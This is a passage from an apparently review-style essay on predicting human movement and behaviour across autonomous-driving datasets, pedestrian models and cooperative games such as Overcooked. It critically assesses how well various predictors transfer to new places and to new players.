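*RetroMotion* (2025) also assumes smooth movement, but uses a much larger network, with 24 million parameters. It represents a path as a sum of cosine waves and leaves out the fastest ones, so 16 numbers per coordinate describe 80 positions. When it was trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, its best path ended an average of 2.84 m from the true final position. Two other large predictors, MTR and Wayformer, were off by 3.14 m, but a third, AutoBot, was off by only 2.41 m. The paper did not test a version without the smoothing on another dataset, so the smoothing may not be why RetroMotion did better than MTR and Wayformer. Within Waymo, the smoothing reduced the final error from 2.15 m to 2.10 m.

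A stronger assumption is that drivers are heading somewhere the road allows. In *Map-Adaptive Goal-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2020) used the lane centerlines on a map to generate possible goal paths for each vehicle. Their network then estimated how likely each goal was and predicted how the vehicle would move toward it. In a new city, the candidate goals come from that city's map, so the network does not have to infer them from the roads in its training data. They report that the method generalized better to a completely new city than existing methods did. It resembles the planning-based predictor from the roundabout study, but the network learns how drivers choose and reach goals instead of deriving this from a reward function.

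Grimm, Abouelazm and Zöllner (2025) returned to using goals, in a predictor designed to transfer between datasets. *COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites that work for the finding that models trained on Argoverse 2 have 20–30% more error on nuScenes, a dataset from the United States and Singapore. The error measure depends on both the final position and the probability given to the best path, so the figure can't be compared directly with those in the table above.

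Another approach is to teach the network more general features before it learns to predict. *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* (2025) hides parts of paths and lanes and trains a network to fill them in. Together with a second pretraining technique, this reduced a similar measure of error on other datasets by 11.8%. Zong and colleagues are more doubtful, since filling gaps in one dataset may teach a network only that dataset's patterns. In their tests, two predictors based on hiding data, one of them Forecast-MAE, transferred poorly. Forecast-MAE also transferred poorly in the 2025 study by Yao and colleagues, but they trained it without the gap-filling step, so that step can't explain their result.

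### Predicting transfer from similarity

Even with many datasets, it is not obvious which one to train on for a new place. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, compared 24 datasets of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They trained one network on all of them to compress the road users in each scene into short lists of numbers, then use those numbers to reconstruct the road users' past movements and predict their later ones. They summarized each dataset by the average and variation of these numbers, and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how poorly one dataset approximates another.

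Next, they trained a reduced version of QCNet on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. The rank correlation between divergence and prediction error was 0.811 (95% confidence interval 0.782 to 0.840), where 1 would mean that both ranked the pairs identically. The ratio of the two datasets' average speeds had a correlation of 0.624 by itself, so this much simpler measure accounts for a good part of the ordering.

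The divergence is 358 when Waymo approximates nuScenes and 36,602 when nuScenes approximates Waymo. This fits earlier findings that models trained on Waymo do much better on nuScenes than models trained on nuScenes do on Waymo. Zong and colleagues point out that Waymo has more turns and fewer straight stretches, which is likely one reason for the difference. A network that has learned turns can usually handle straight roads too, but one trained mostly on straight roads is less reliable on turns.

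The similarity between datasets depended on more than where they were recorded and with what equipment. Three German highway datasets overlapped, but a Chinese highway dataset grouped with two American ones. Several datasets recorded by drones resembled others recorded from cars. Westny and colleagues had converted all the datasets to a common format, which probably removed some of the differences in recording. Their measure still combines the effects of behavior, roads and sensors, so a large divergence does not show that people drive differently.

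Part of the high correlation also comes from easy cases. Five of the datasets contain only pedestrians, so 190 of the 552 pairs move a model between pedestrians and mostly motorized or mixed traffic, where most engineers would expect trouble without a divergence score. The correlation among the remaining pairs would better show whether the score helps in choosing between two plausible sources.

The method cannot be used for a place with no human data, because calculating the divergence requires recordings from that place. It can help someone with a small local sample choose which larger dataset to add. A modeler with no recordings could still estimate typical speeds from speed limits and choose a dataset with similar speeds, but this is less precise.

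### Adapting a predictor to Korean roads

Local recordings can greatly improve a network trained on data from another country. Park and colleagues tested a version of QCNet, trained on the American dataset Argoverse 2, in two South Korean cities, Daejeon and Sejong. They compared it with a network trained only on Korean data and with two adapted versions of the American network. For one version they adjusted the whole network, and for the other they kept the encoder, which turns a scene into an internal description, and adjusted only the decoder, which turns that description into paths.

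| Training | Average error | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 only | 0.767 | 1.460 |
| Korean data only | 0.540 | 2.720 |
| Argoverse 2, then whole network on Korean data | 0.205 | 0.721 |
| Argoverse 2, then decoder on Korean data | 0.182 | 0.444 |

Adjusting the decoder reduced the average error by 76% compared with the unadapted network. Park and colleagues emphasize a 66% reduction compared with training on Korean data alone, but that comparison is less reliable. The Korean-only network's final error is five times its average error, whereas the ratio for the other three networks is between about two and three and a half. Park and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of data, but the training may have gone badly.

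The researchers suggest that adaptation taught the network Korean driving habits, such as aggressive lane changes and frequent cut-ins. The network may also have adapted to how and where the data were recorded. The Korean scenes have only two seconds of history, compared with five in Argoverse 2, and two vehicles collected all the data on predefined routes. The test scenes therefore probably show many of the same roads as the training scenes, through the same sensors. A test on Korean roads outside those routes would show how much of the improvement carries over.

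The experiment does not show how little local data would be enough, because Park and colleagues used the whole Korean training set, about 494,000 trajectories, in every adapted version. Many of these trajectories overlap, since they come from about 28,800 recorded frames, but this is still far more data than a car would have on its first day in a new city. Training on 1%, 10% and 100% of the set would have shown how quickly the error falls as data is added. Adjusting only part of a network should reduce the need for data, and *Towards Generalizable Trajectory Prediction Using Dual-Level Representation Learning And Adaptive Prompting* goes further by freezing the main network and tuning only a small number of added inputs, called prompts. But even with few parameters to tune, a few recordings may not be enough, especially if they contain no examples of the local habit that matters.

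Adapting a network to a new dataset can also make it worse on the old one. For 20 pairs of datasets, Westny and colleagues retrained networks on the second dataset and tested them again on the first. Performance on the first generally dropped more when the datasets were less alike. The rank correlation was 0.729, but with so few pairs the confidence interval is wide, from 0.403 to 0.913. A car that crosses a border every day may therefore need to keep both its original and its retrained predictor.

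## Pedestrians in places where nobody has been recorded

Lanes rule out most of the places a car could go next, but a pedestrian crossing a lobby has no lane, so a predictor has to work from where the person is heading and what is in the way. Robotics researchers built a planning-based predictor for this problem more than a decade before Sun and colleagues applied one to roundabouts.

### Learning what a path costs

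Ziebart, Ratliff and colleagues (2009), in *Planning-based Prediction for Pedestrians*, assume that people walk fairly efficiently toward a destination. Their method learns from recorded walks how much people avoid various features of a room, such as closeness to an obstacle, and gives each feature a penalty. It adds up the penalties along each path and uses the Boltzmann formula to convert the total into a probability. Because the penalties depend on features rather than specific locations, the researchers could apply the model after the room had changed, or in an entirely different room. They wanted robots to plan paths that save time without getting in people's way.

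Suppose there are only two ways around a table to a door. Each step costs 1, and a step beside furniture costs 1 more. The left path has 10 steps in the open, for a cost of 10. The right path has 8 steps, 3 of them beside the table, for a cost of 11. The model predicts that 73% of people will go left. Now someone moves the table so that it borders 3 steps of the left path instead. The left path now costs 13 and the right path 8, and the model predicts that over 99% will go right.

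*Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (2019), a survey of the field, calls this work influential and lists several methods that build on it. One early extension addressed a weakness of the planner. Given only a person's position and destination, the planner predicts the same next step whichever direction they came from, although people seldom turn on the spot. Adding recent movements to the planner's description of the person would fix this, but the number of situations to plan for would grow very quickly. In *Inverse Optimal Heuristic Control for Imitation Learning* (2009), Ratliff, Ziebart and colleagues kept the simple planner and added the angles between the person's recent steps, the kind of input that behavior cloning uses. They trained the combined model on 20 walks recorded by a laser tracker in an office. On 20 other walks from the same office, it predicted people's movements better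 than the planner alone.

The same paper has a larger experiment on taxi drivers, which is more informative about transfer even though it used a single road network. The models knew each driver's destination and had to predict the next turn. A model that counted earlier drivers' choices was right 86.2% of the time. The combined model was right 90.8% of the time when its costs depended only on general features of a road, such as its length, speed limit and number of lanes. Adding a separate cost for each stretch of road raised this to 91.9%. Those separate costs would be useless in another city, but they added only 1.1 percentage points even where the researchers had estimated them.

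### From one parking lot to another

In *Activity Forecasting* (2012), Kitani, Ziebart and colleagues transferred learned preferences between two outdoor scenes. They had 56 surveillance videos of scene A and 36 of scene B, showing people walking to a parked car, leaving one or passing through. An image-recognition algorithm labeled surroundings such as sidewalk, grass, cars and buildings. A planner then learned a weight for each kind of surface or object and for the distance to it. In one example, the planner predicted that a person would stay on the sidewalk, although cutting across the parking lot was shorter, because most people in the training videos had used the sidewalk.

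Within the scenes, the planner assigned a probability of about 20% (geometric mean) to each step people took. A model that used only the neighboring squares of ground assigned 14%, and one that counted past movements at each location assigned 12%. Choosing at random among the nine possible moves would give 11%, so counting did little better than chance with this little data. However, the planner was given each person's destination, which neither of the other models could use. In a separate test without the destination, the planner's predictions were close to their best after roughly the first third of a walk.

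For the transfer test, the researchers measured the typical distance, in pixels on a map of the ground, between a person's path and paths sampled from the model.

| Weights learned from | Tested on scene A | Tested on scene B |
|---|---|---|
| Scene A | 9.85 | 7.49 |
| Scene B | 10.44 | 8.98 |

On scene A, weights learned from scene B performed 6% worse than scene A's own. On scene B, scene A's weights performed 17% better than scene B's own, which Kitani and colleagues attribute to the larger number of training walks from scene A. If that is right, more data from elsewhere helped more than a little local data. The weights transferred less well in the related task of reconstructing a path from unreliable tracking, where using scene B's weights on scene A raised the error from 3.26 to 4.92.

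The transfer test included no cloned model. The model that counted movements at each location could not have been applied to a new scene, but the one that looked at neighboring squares could have been. Its result would have shown how much of the success came from planning and how much from describing places by their features. The two scenes also had much in common, since people in both were walking to and from parked cars. The weights don't cover escalators or ticket barriers, so a modeler would have to guess how people treat them.

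Later work extended the approach to people who respond to each other. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds* (2024) inferred the rewards of several pedestrians at once from a few recorded paths at a busy campus intersection. Its method predicted their movements more accurately than behavior cloning or the single-person version. This is evidence that the theory reduces the data needed, which is a different advantage from working in a new place.

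### Forces instead of plans

Architects had a similar problem before roboticists did, because nobody can record how people will leave a stadium that is still a drawing. Many of the simulators they use rely on the social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995. It treats a pedestrian as a particle that a goal attracts and that other people and walls repel. In a simple form, the velocity $\mathbf v$ changes as

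$$\frac{d\mathbf v}{dt} = \frac{v_0\,\mathbf e - \mathbf v}{\tau} + \sum_j A\,e^{-d_j/B}\,\mathbf n_j$$

The first term pulls the person toward their preferred speed $v_0$ in the direction $\mathbf e$ of the goal, over a time of about $\tau$. The second adds a push away from each person or wall $j$, where $d_j$ is the distance to it, $\mathbf n_j$ points away from it, and $A$ and $B$ set the strength and range of the push. Suppose someone with a preferred speed of 1.3 m/s and $\tau = 0.5$ s is walking at 1 m/s toward a goal behind a pillar. The first term accelerates them toward the goal at 0.6 m/s². With $A = 2$ m/s² and $B = 0.3$ m, the pillar's push is 0.07 m/s² at a distance of 1 m. At 0.3 m it is 0.74 m/s², which is stronger than the pull toward the goal.

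The equation doesn't account for planning ahead. If a long wall stands between a simulated person and the exit, the person walks up to it and stays there, so the simulator also needs a route or a series of intermediate goals. With those, a designer can draw the walls, decide how many people start where, and see where queues form. *Review of Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods* (Korbmacher and Tordeux, 2021) describes this as the main use of such models, along with planning evacuations and outdoor events. Because the parameters have physical meanings, a modeler can also change them without new data, for example to increase the distance people try to keep from each other during a pandemic.

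Researchers usually check these models by comparing the simulated flow of people at each crowd density with measurements, and by looking for patterns seen in real crowds, such as lanes of people walking in opposite directions or clogging at narrow exits. The lanes aren't written into the equation, so their appearance is some evidence that it captures how people avoid each other. But a model can predict the flow through a door correctly and still be wrong about each person who uses it, as McFadden's forecast was for individual commuters. The parameters also vary with age, culture and the kind of crowd, and researchers disagree about their values. A simulation of an unbuilt station therefore depends on the assumption that its passengers will behave like the people in the experiments used to set its parameters.

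### Comparisons with neural networks

Korbmacher and Tordeux conclude that neural networks have made the social force model's usefulness questionable for predicting individual pedestrians' movements over a few seconds. They collected six studies that compared the model with Social-LSTM, a recurrent network from 2016 that combines information about nearby pedestrians. Social-LSTM had the lower average error in five studies, and in the median study the social force model's error was 64% higher. Social-LSTM predicted the final position more accurately in only four studies.

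These figures are less reliable than they look. The average errors reported for the social force model range from 0.37 m to 4.28 m. Over the 4.8 seconds that most such studies predict, someone walking at 1.3 m/s is on average 3.4 m from their starting point. Unless the study with the 4.28 m error predicted further ahead, its result would be worse than predicting that everyone stands still, which suggests a badly calibrated model. The network's average error also varies, from 0.08 m to 0.72 m across nine studies that reported it for the same public recordings under the same rules.

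Few of the comparisons tested the models on an unfamiliar layout. The original Social-LSTM study did, by training on some scenes and testing on another. The network had an average error of 0.27 m and a final error of 0.61 m, compared with 0.39 m and 0.60 m for the social force model. The 0.12 m difference in average error is much smaller than the spread among the nine studies, so it is weak evidence that the network predicts better in new places.

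The comparisons are also weak evidence about buildings, because they mostly involve a few people in open space, while an evacuation model has to predict what hundreds of people do at a door. Korbmacher and Tordeux write that nobody had yet shown that neural networks could simulate large crowds. A useful test would fit both kinds of model to recordings from several buildings, then use them to predict the queues and exit times in another building with different corridors. The test should also include hybrid models. Some of these put social forces inside a network, while others use a network to estimate the forces' parameters or train a network on simulated crowds.

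### Assuming that people keep walking

The constant-velocity model is an even simpler theory, with no goals or forces. It takes a person's last observed step and repeats it. It has nothing to fit, so it needs no human data for training. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared it with the leading neural predictors of the time on the two standard collections of recordings, which contain 1,950 pedestrians in five scenes. They tested the networks on each scene after training them on the other four, so every test was in a new place. The predictors received 3.2 seconds of movement and predicted the next 4.8 seconds. The table gives average errors in meters for two of the networks, RED and SR-LSTM.

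| Test scene | Constant velocity | RED | SR-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH-Uni | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Hotel | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Zara1 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Zara2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| UCY-Uni | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Two other networks, Social GAN and SoPhie, each predict 20 possible paths, and only the most accurate one is scored. To compare the constant-velocity method on the same terms, the researchers made 20 versions of its prediction by randomly changing the direction, typically by up to 25 degrees. The constant-velocity method had an average error of 0.28 m, compared with 0.32 m for Social GAN and 0.54 m for SoPhie, although Social GAN was more accurate in three of the five scenes.

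Almost all of RED's disadvantage comes from the Hotel scene, where most people walk up or down the picture. In the other scenes, most walk across it. A network can learn the usual direction from the training scenes and wrongly predict it where the walkways run the other way. When Schöller and colleagues trained RED on positions in the picture, its error at the hotel was 1.59 m. Training it on steps relative to the person's last position reduced this to 0.45 m, and randomly rotating the training paths reduced it to 0.30 m. The rotations keep RED from learning that people prefer one side of the picture, and the constant-velocity model has no such preference built in. Even with the rotations, RED's average error over the five scenes was 0.41 m, no better than constant velocity.

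Networks given only a person's last step predicted as well as those given all 3.2 seconds of movement. Adding the neighbors' past positions made the predictions slightly worse. Even adding their future positions, which no robot could have, did not help. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions between pedestrians are too complex to predict from past movements, and that in most cases they hardly affect people's paths.

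The second part of that conclusion depends on the recordings. If nearly everyone in a benchmark walks straight for five seconds, modeling how people step around each other improves predictions little on average, even if it would prevent most collisions. A robot in a crowded corridor needs good predictions for the few people who turn. The constant-velocity model predicts that someone approaching a wall will walk through it. This error matters little in an open square, but it would make the model useless for designing a building or predicting half a minute ahead.

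The networks in this comparison date from 2018 and 2019, so their results do not show that current networks would lose. But constant velocity is still in use. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) describes a robot planner that uses it to predict people on straight paths. A robot that revises its plan several times a second may only need predictions that are right for the next second or two. Longer predictions still need to account for goals and obstacles, and there is little published evidence that learned goals carry over to new places, much of it from Kitani and colleagues' two scenes.

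### Lowering confidence when people do something unexpected

Any of these theories will sometimes be wrong about the person in front of the robot. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) uses the person's movements to detect this. Its model assumes that people walk straight to a goal, with Boltzmann noise, and the robot continually estimates the noise parameter $\beta$. Modelers usually treat $\beta$ as a measure of how rational the person is, but here it measures how well the model explains what the person is doing now.

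The robot keeps about ten possible values of $\beta$ and a probability for each. After every step $u$ that the person takes from position $x$, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\beta) = \frac{P(u \mid x, \beta)\; b(\beta)}{\sum_{\beta'} P(u \mid x, \beta')\; b(\beta')}$$

Take just two values. Under the high one, the person goes straight toward the goal with probability 0.90 and to either side with probability 0.05 each. Under the low one, all three directions have a probability of about 0.33. The robot starts with even odds, and the person steps to the left. Its belief in the confident model becomes

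$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.33 \times 0.5} \approx 0.13$$

A second step to the left reduces the belief to about 0.02. If the person then walks toward the goal again, four steps are enough to raise it back above one half. The actual system recovers somewhat faster because it moves all the probabilities slightly toward each other between steps, so that old observations count for less.

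The robot mixes the predictions for the different values of $\beta$ according to its current belief, and rejects any plan that passes through a point where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. Suppose a small drone plans to fly through a spot where the confident model gives a 0.1% chance of colliding with the person and the vague model gives 4%. While the drone's belief in the confident model is 0.95, the combined risk is about 0.3% and it flies on. If that belief drops to 0.13, the risk is 3.5%, so the drone has to go around or wait.

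To test the method, the researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. In one room, people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list. In another, they had to walk around spilled coffee that was missing from the drone's map. In the third, they visited two goals on the list and then returned to their starting point, which was not on it. Two other drones kept $\beta$ fixed, one at 10 (always confident predictions) and the other at 0.05 (always vague predictions).

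All three drones did about equally well when the model was right. Near the coffee, the adaptive drone stayed farther from people than the others did and reached its goal sooner. With the unlisted goal, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster. It did not have to trade time for safety in these tests, because it was cautious only when the person departed from the model. However, both alternatives were extreme, and a drone with a fixed $\beta$ of 1, say, might have performed more like the adaptive one.

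The drone that always made vague predictions also came closer to people near the coffee, possibly because a low $\beta$ describes someone who wanders. After nine random steps, a wanderer is typically about three step lengths from where they began, whereas a person walking around a puddle may be eight or nine away. So even with a low $\beta$, a person can arrive somewhere sooner than the drone predicts. The more cautious fallback for adversarial pedestrians does not have this problem, because it avoids every place the person could reach.

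The 1% limit trades some of the robot's freedom to move for safety. Fisac and colleagues point out that if predictions spread over too much of the room, the robot may hardly be able to move, so its operator has to choose an acceptable risk. The limit applies to each moment rather than to the whole flight, because the planner saves time by checking risk that way. A flight with a 1% risk at each of ten moments could therefore have a total risk between 1% and 10%. Constant replanning reduces the danger, since the drone can change course before it reaches the later moments.

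These tests involved one person at a time, and recorded people can't react to a drone. Computing speed becomes a constraint in busier places, because the robot has to repeat the calculation for everyone it sees. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up this calculation.

Faster computation does not improve the robot's model of how people move. Sun and colleagues' system could switch to a second predictor when the first one failed, but a robot that only lowers $\beta$ keeps the same model and makes less confident predictions with it. It does not infer that there is coffee on the floor, so unless someone adds the spill to its map, the tenth person to walk around it will lower the robot's confidence just as the first did.

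## Predicting players in cooking and building games

In cooperative games, the rules define how players score, so researchers know roughly what players want, and a wrong prediction points to a wrong assumption about how people pursue it. By contrast, when a person walks around a spill that is missing from a drone's map, the drone can't distinguish an unexpected goal from an odd route to an ordinary one.

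Much of this research uses a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues built it for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Each kitchen is a small grid with two cooks. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 steps, pour it into a dish and deliver it, which earns the pair 20 points. The study used five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other if they go in opposite directions. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can deliver a soup alone.

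### Why self-play agents cooperate poorly with people

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, so it needs no human data. This method has produced agents that do very well against human experts at Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistake only helps the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a plan that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and the pair earns only 1.

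To give an agent a more realistic partner, Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing online and kept 12 to 17 games of about three minutes for each kitchen. They divided the recordings into two groups and trained a behavior clone on each group. A new agent then learned by playing with one clone, and the other clone stood in for a person in the tests. Because they had so few recordings, the researchers gave the clones 64 hand-designed features, such as the relative position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state of the game. Some clones still got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made them act randomly after three steps in the same position.

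Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves. With the stand-in, they struggled to match the score of a clone in the same role, while the agent that had trained with a clone did better than either. The researchers also tested planners in two of the kitchens. A planner given a perfect model of the stand-in scored well, but one that relied on the other clone's predictions often got stuck in a loop with its partner and scored little or nothing. The loops persisted because neither the clones nor the planner chose actions at random in these tests.

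Next, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of three agents: an ordinary self-play agent, one that had trained within a small population of agents, or the one that had trained with a clone. The clone-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other agents in the remaining two. The researchers left out 41 games, many of them because the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, so players may want something other than a high score even when the game states one. With those games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the ordinary self-play agent fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

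The self-play agents also predicted the participants' actions poorly. In Coordination Ring, they usually settled on one direction for each part of the task and kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people moved aside. Two directions can be equally good, so assuming that people play well is not enough to predict which one they will choose.

Some participants learned to work around the agent's habits during a game. The clones could not adapt, which may be why the differences between agents were smaller with real people than in simulation. Clones also act more randomly than self-play agents, so training with one may simply prepare an agent for more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely but could not rule it out. Later researchers built agents that cooperate without predicting anyone, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve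 Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested such agents in the same kitchens with clones of human players and with 73 real people.

### Assigning probabilities to whole policies

Carroll and colleagues needed new recordings for every kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan tried to predict players from the rules and the score alone. Their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies instead of single choices or paths:

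$$P(\pi) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, J(\pi)\big)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns on average, with later rewards counting slightly less. The model assumes that a player has settled on one policy, so each action is evidence about which one it is. To predict the next action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the model averages over all policies and gives more weight to those that explain the player's earlier actions:

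$$P(a_t \mid \text{history}) = \int \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(\pi \mid \text{history})\; d\pi$$

Suppose a cook can carry onions around the left or right side of a counter. Always going left is worth 10 points, always going right 9, and choosing at random each trip 9.5. If these are the only policies and $\beta = 1$, the model predicts a 34% chance that the cook first goes right. A trip to the right rules out the policy of always going left and raises the chance of going right again to 77%. A second trip raises it to 85%. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality would make the same prediction before every trip.

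The predictions also depend on how much weight each policy has before the reward is taken into account. The example gives all three policies equal weight. Laidlaw and Dragan gave more initial weight to policies that nearly always do the same thing in the same state. Predictions of real players were worse when the initial weights favored consistency less. The model therefore assumes both that people try to score and that they have stable habits.

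There are far too many policies to list, so the researchers trained a neural network to generate them. The network receives the state of the game and 1,000 random numbers, and each set of numbers makes it follow a different policy. Training maximizes the average of $\beta J(\pi) - d(\pi)$. The first term favors policies that score well. The penalty $d(\pi)$ comes from a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the generated policies from those the generator produces with its initial weights. The penalty is high for policies that are easy to distinguish from the initial ones, which keeps the generator from producing the same high-scoring policy every time.

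Finally, the researchers sampled 50,000 policies, played a game with each, and trained a transformer to predict the next action from the game so far. The transformer is an imitation model, but it imitates players simulated from a theory, much as the option-pricing network in the section on economics first learned from simulated data. The method requires a simulator of the kitchen and a new round of training for each layout, but no recordings of people.

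### Predictions for real players

A common measure of such predictions is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the player's action. A lower loss is better, and a model that gives all six actions equal probability has a loss of $\ln 6$, about 1.79.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on Carroll and colleagues' recordings from three kitchens. Ordinary Boltzmann rationality and a self-play agent predicted no better than random guessing in all three. Their model, which had learned from no human games, predicted nearly as well as a clone trained on other games from the same kitchen. It did especially well when a player repeatedly made the same poor choice in the same situation.

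The comparison with random guessing makes Boltzmann rationality look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were waits, and an efficient player has little reason to wait. Boltzmann rationality predicted better once the researchers removed the waits, though still less well than the clone and the new model. They also tried a version of the new model with random policies and no reward. Its loss was close to the clone's, but mostly because it kept predicting waits, and it did poorly on the other actions. Knowing the reward therefore helped, though the benefit was barely visible in the overall loss.

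The clone also had a disadvantage, because it received only the current state, while the new model could use up to three minutes of the same person's play. Some of the new model's success may come from learning about the player, which a clone with memory could also do. The researchers also tested an untrained network that learned from the current player alone, updating it after each action. It generally predicted less well than either the clone or the new model, so a few minutes of play were not enough without some earlier knowledge.

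Agents that trained with players simulated by the new model cooperated better than those that trained with Boltzmann-rational players. However, the partner in this test was again a clone of human players, not a real person. Giving the agents a memory of their partner's actions made little difference, even though the model's main advantage is that it learns from those actions. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

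### Starting a clone from optimal play

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, kept imitation learning but changed the network's starting weights. These weights are usually random, so an untrained network acts nearly at random. But people playing a game are usually closer to playing perfectly than to acting at random. The researchers therefore trained a network by self-play first and then on recorded human actions. With few recordings, the starting weights strongly influence the result, so they act as a prior. Since the network has already learned to make soup through self-play, it only has to learn from the recordings how people differ from good players.

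The kitchens came from a set of about 10 trillion possible layouts, of which self-play covered about 1.5 million. The clones then learned from one recorded game in each of 40 kitchens, and the researchers tested them in five others, ranging from easy to hard. The clones received the full state of the game because features that suited every layout would have been difficult to design. In one version, the researchers froze every layer of the self-play network except the last, so the recordings could change only how the network turned its existing representation of the kitchen into actions.

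The humans in this study were simulated. Each one chose its next task, planned the moves for it, and waited with a probability of one half at each step, a rate the researchers set to match real players. Because the humans were simulated, the researchers could compare each clone with the exact behavior it was supposed to copy.

The plain clone had a loss of 1.60 in the test kitchens. The two clones that started from self-play had losses of 1.70 without the frozen layers and 1.61 with them, so starting from self-play did not improve the loss. But when each clone played with a copy of itself, the plain one delivered no soups in any of the five kitchens. Both clones that started from self-play delivered soups, and their scores were much closer to those of the simulated people.

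The researchers then trained agents to cooperate with each clone and tested them with the simulated people. Agents trained with the clones from self-play scored highest in almost every test kitchen, though sometimes only narrowly. Agents trained with the plain clone did worse than ordinary self-play agents, the reverse of Carroll and colleagues' result. Training with a clone that has not learned how to play can be worse than assuming perfect play. The clones in the earlier study used hand-designed features, which supplied some of the knowledge that self-play supplies here.

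This test suits the method because the simulated people chose and planned their tasks much as a good player would. They scored far lower than self-play agents mainly because they often waited. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two other kinds of simulated player, which also made some mistakes in choosing tasks and moves. Real players may also misunderstand the rules or never notice a shortcut, and the study doesn't show how well starting from self-play would help predict such behavior.

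### Low loss without any soup

The losses were similar because players wait on about 55% of steps, mostly because the game runs faster than people act. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) notes that the game was designed for ten steps a second, while people typically take only three or four actions a second. The original recordings ran more slowly, at about 1,200 steps in three minutes, but someone acting at that rate would still wait on 40–55% of steps.

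Suppose a player waits on 55% of steps and otherwise makes the one sensible move. Model A knows how often the player waits but nothing else, so it gives waiting a probability of 55% and each of the other five actions 9%. Model B always knows the sensible move but expects the player to hurry. It gives that move 90%, waiting 8% and the other four actions 0.5% each. Their losses can be divided into two parts:

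| Model | Loss from whether the player waits | Loss from which move they make | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.72 | 1.41 |
| B | 1.43 | 0.01 | 1.44 |

Model A has the slightly lower total, but a cook it controlled would wander at random. A cook controlled by Model B would deliver soup too quickly. A modeler could correct B by changing one number, the probability of waiting, whereas A would have to learn the whole task.

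The plain clone resembled model A. Yang and colleagues found that it overpredicted waiting so much that, on steps where the simulated player waited, its loss was lower than the loss from using the player's true probabilities. No model can do better than the true probabilities on average over all steps, so the clone's total loss on the other steps must be higher than theirs by at least as much.

Comparing scores can be just as misleading. When the researchers fitted their simulated players to real recordings, the type whose scores best matched people's predicted individual actions poorly. It waited on purpose only 4% of the time, and its loss of 3.19 was much worse than random guessing. The type used in the main experiments had a loss of 1.62 but a less realistic score. The researchers point out that a model that memorized its training games would match human scores perfectly but be useless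 in a new kitchen.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) used both kinds of measure in a building game based on Minecraft. A player sees the outline of a house and builds it by placing and breaking blocks. The paper compared eight models of the player. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning, without human data, and one of these approximated Boltzmann rationality. Three were clones trained on some or all of 18 recordings of five people. The other three used piKL, a method that looks ahead for actions that earn reward but favors those to which a clone assigns high probability. The table shows the best clone, the piKL model built on it, and both models without human data. The losses are for people building alone.

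| Model | Loss | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate Boltzmann rationality | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero (reinforcement learning with search) | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The game has more than 20,000 possible actions, so giving them all the same probability would produce a loss of about 9.9. The Boltzmann-like model had an even higher loss, because it gave high probability to actions that people did not take. The clone had the lowest loss but built too slowly, probably because its small errors compounded over the game. Adding planning raised the loss only slightly and brought the building speed close to real people's. Planning can correct a clone's mistakes in this way only if the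 modeler knows the goal, which here is the house in the outline.

In this study, clones that remembered the game so far predicted people better than clones without memory. Laidlaw and Dragan's clone had no memory, so their comparison may understate how well cloning can predict people.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a building assistant with each player model. In simulation, the models that combined cloning with planning seemed to produce the best assistants. One of these assistants then helped real participants, who needed significantly fewer actions to finish a house than they did alone. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. They did not try assistants trained with the other player models, so it is unclear how much the more realistic model contributed.

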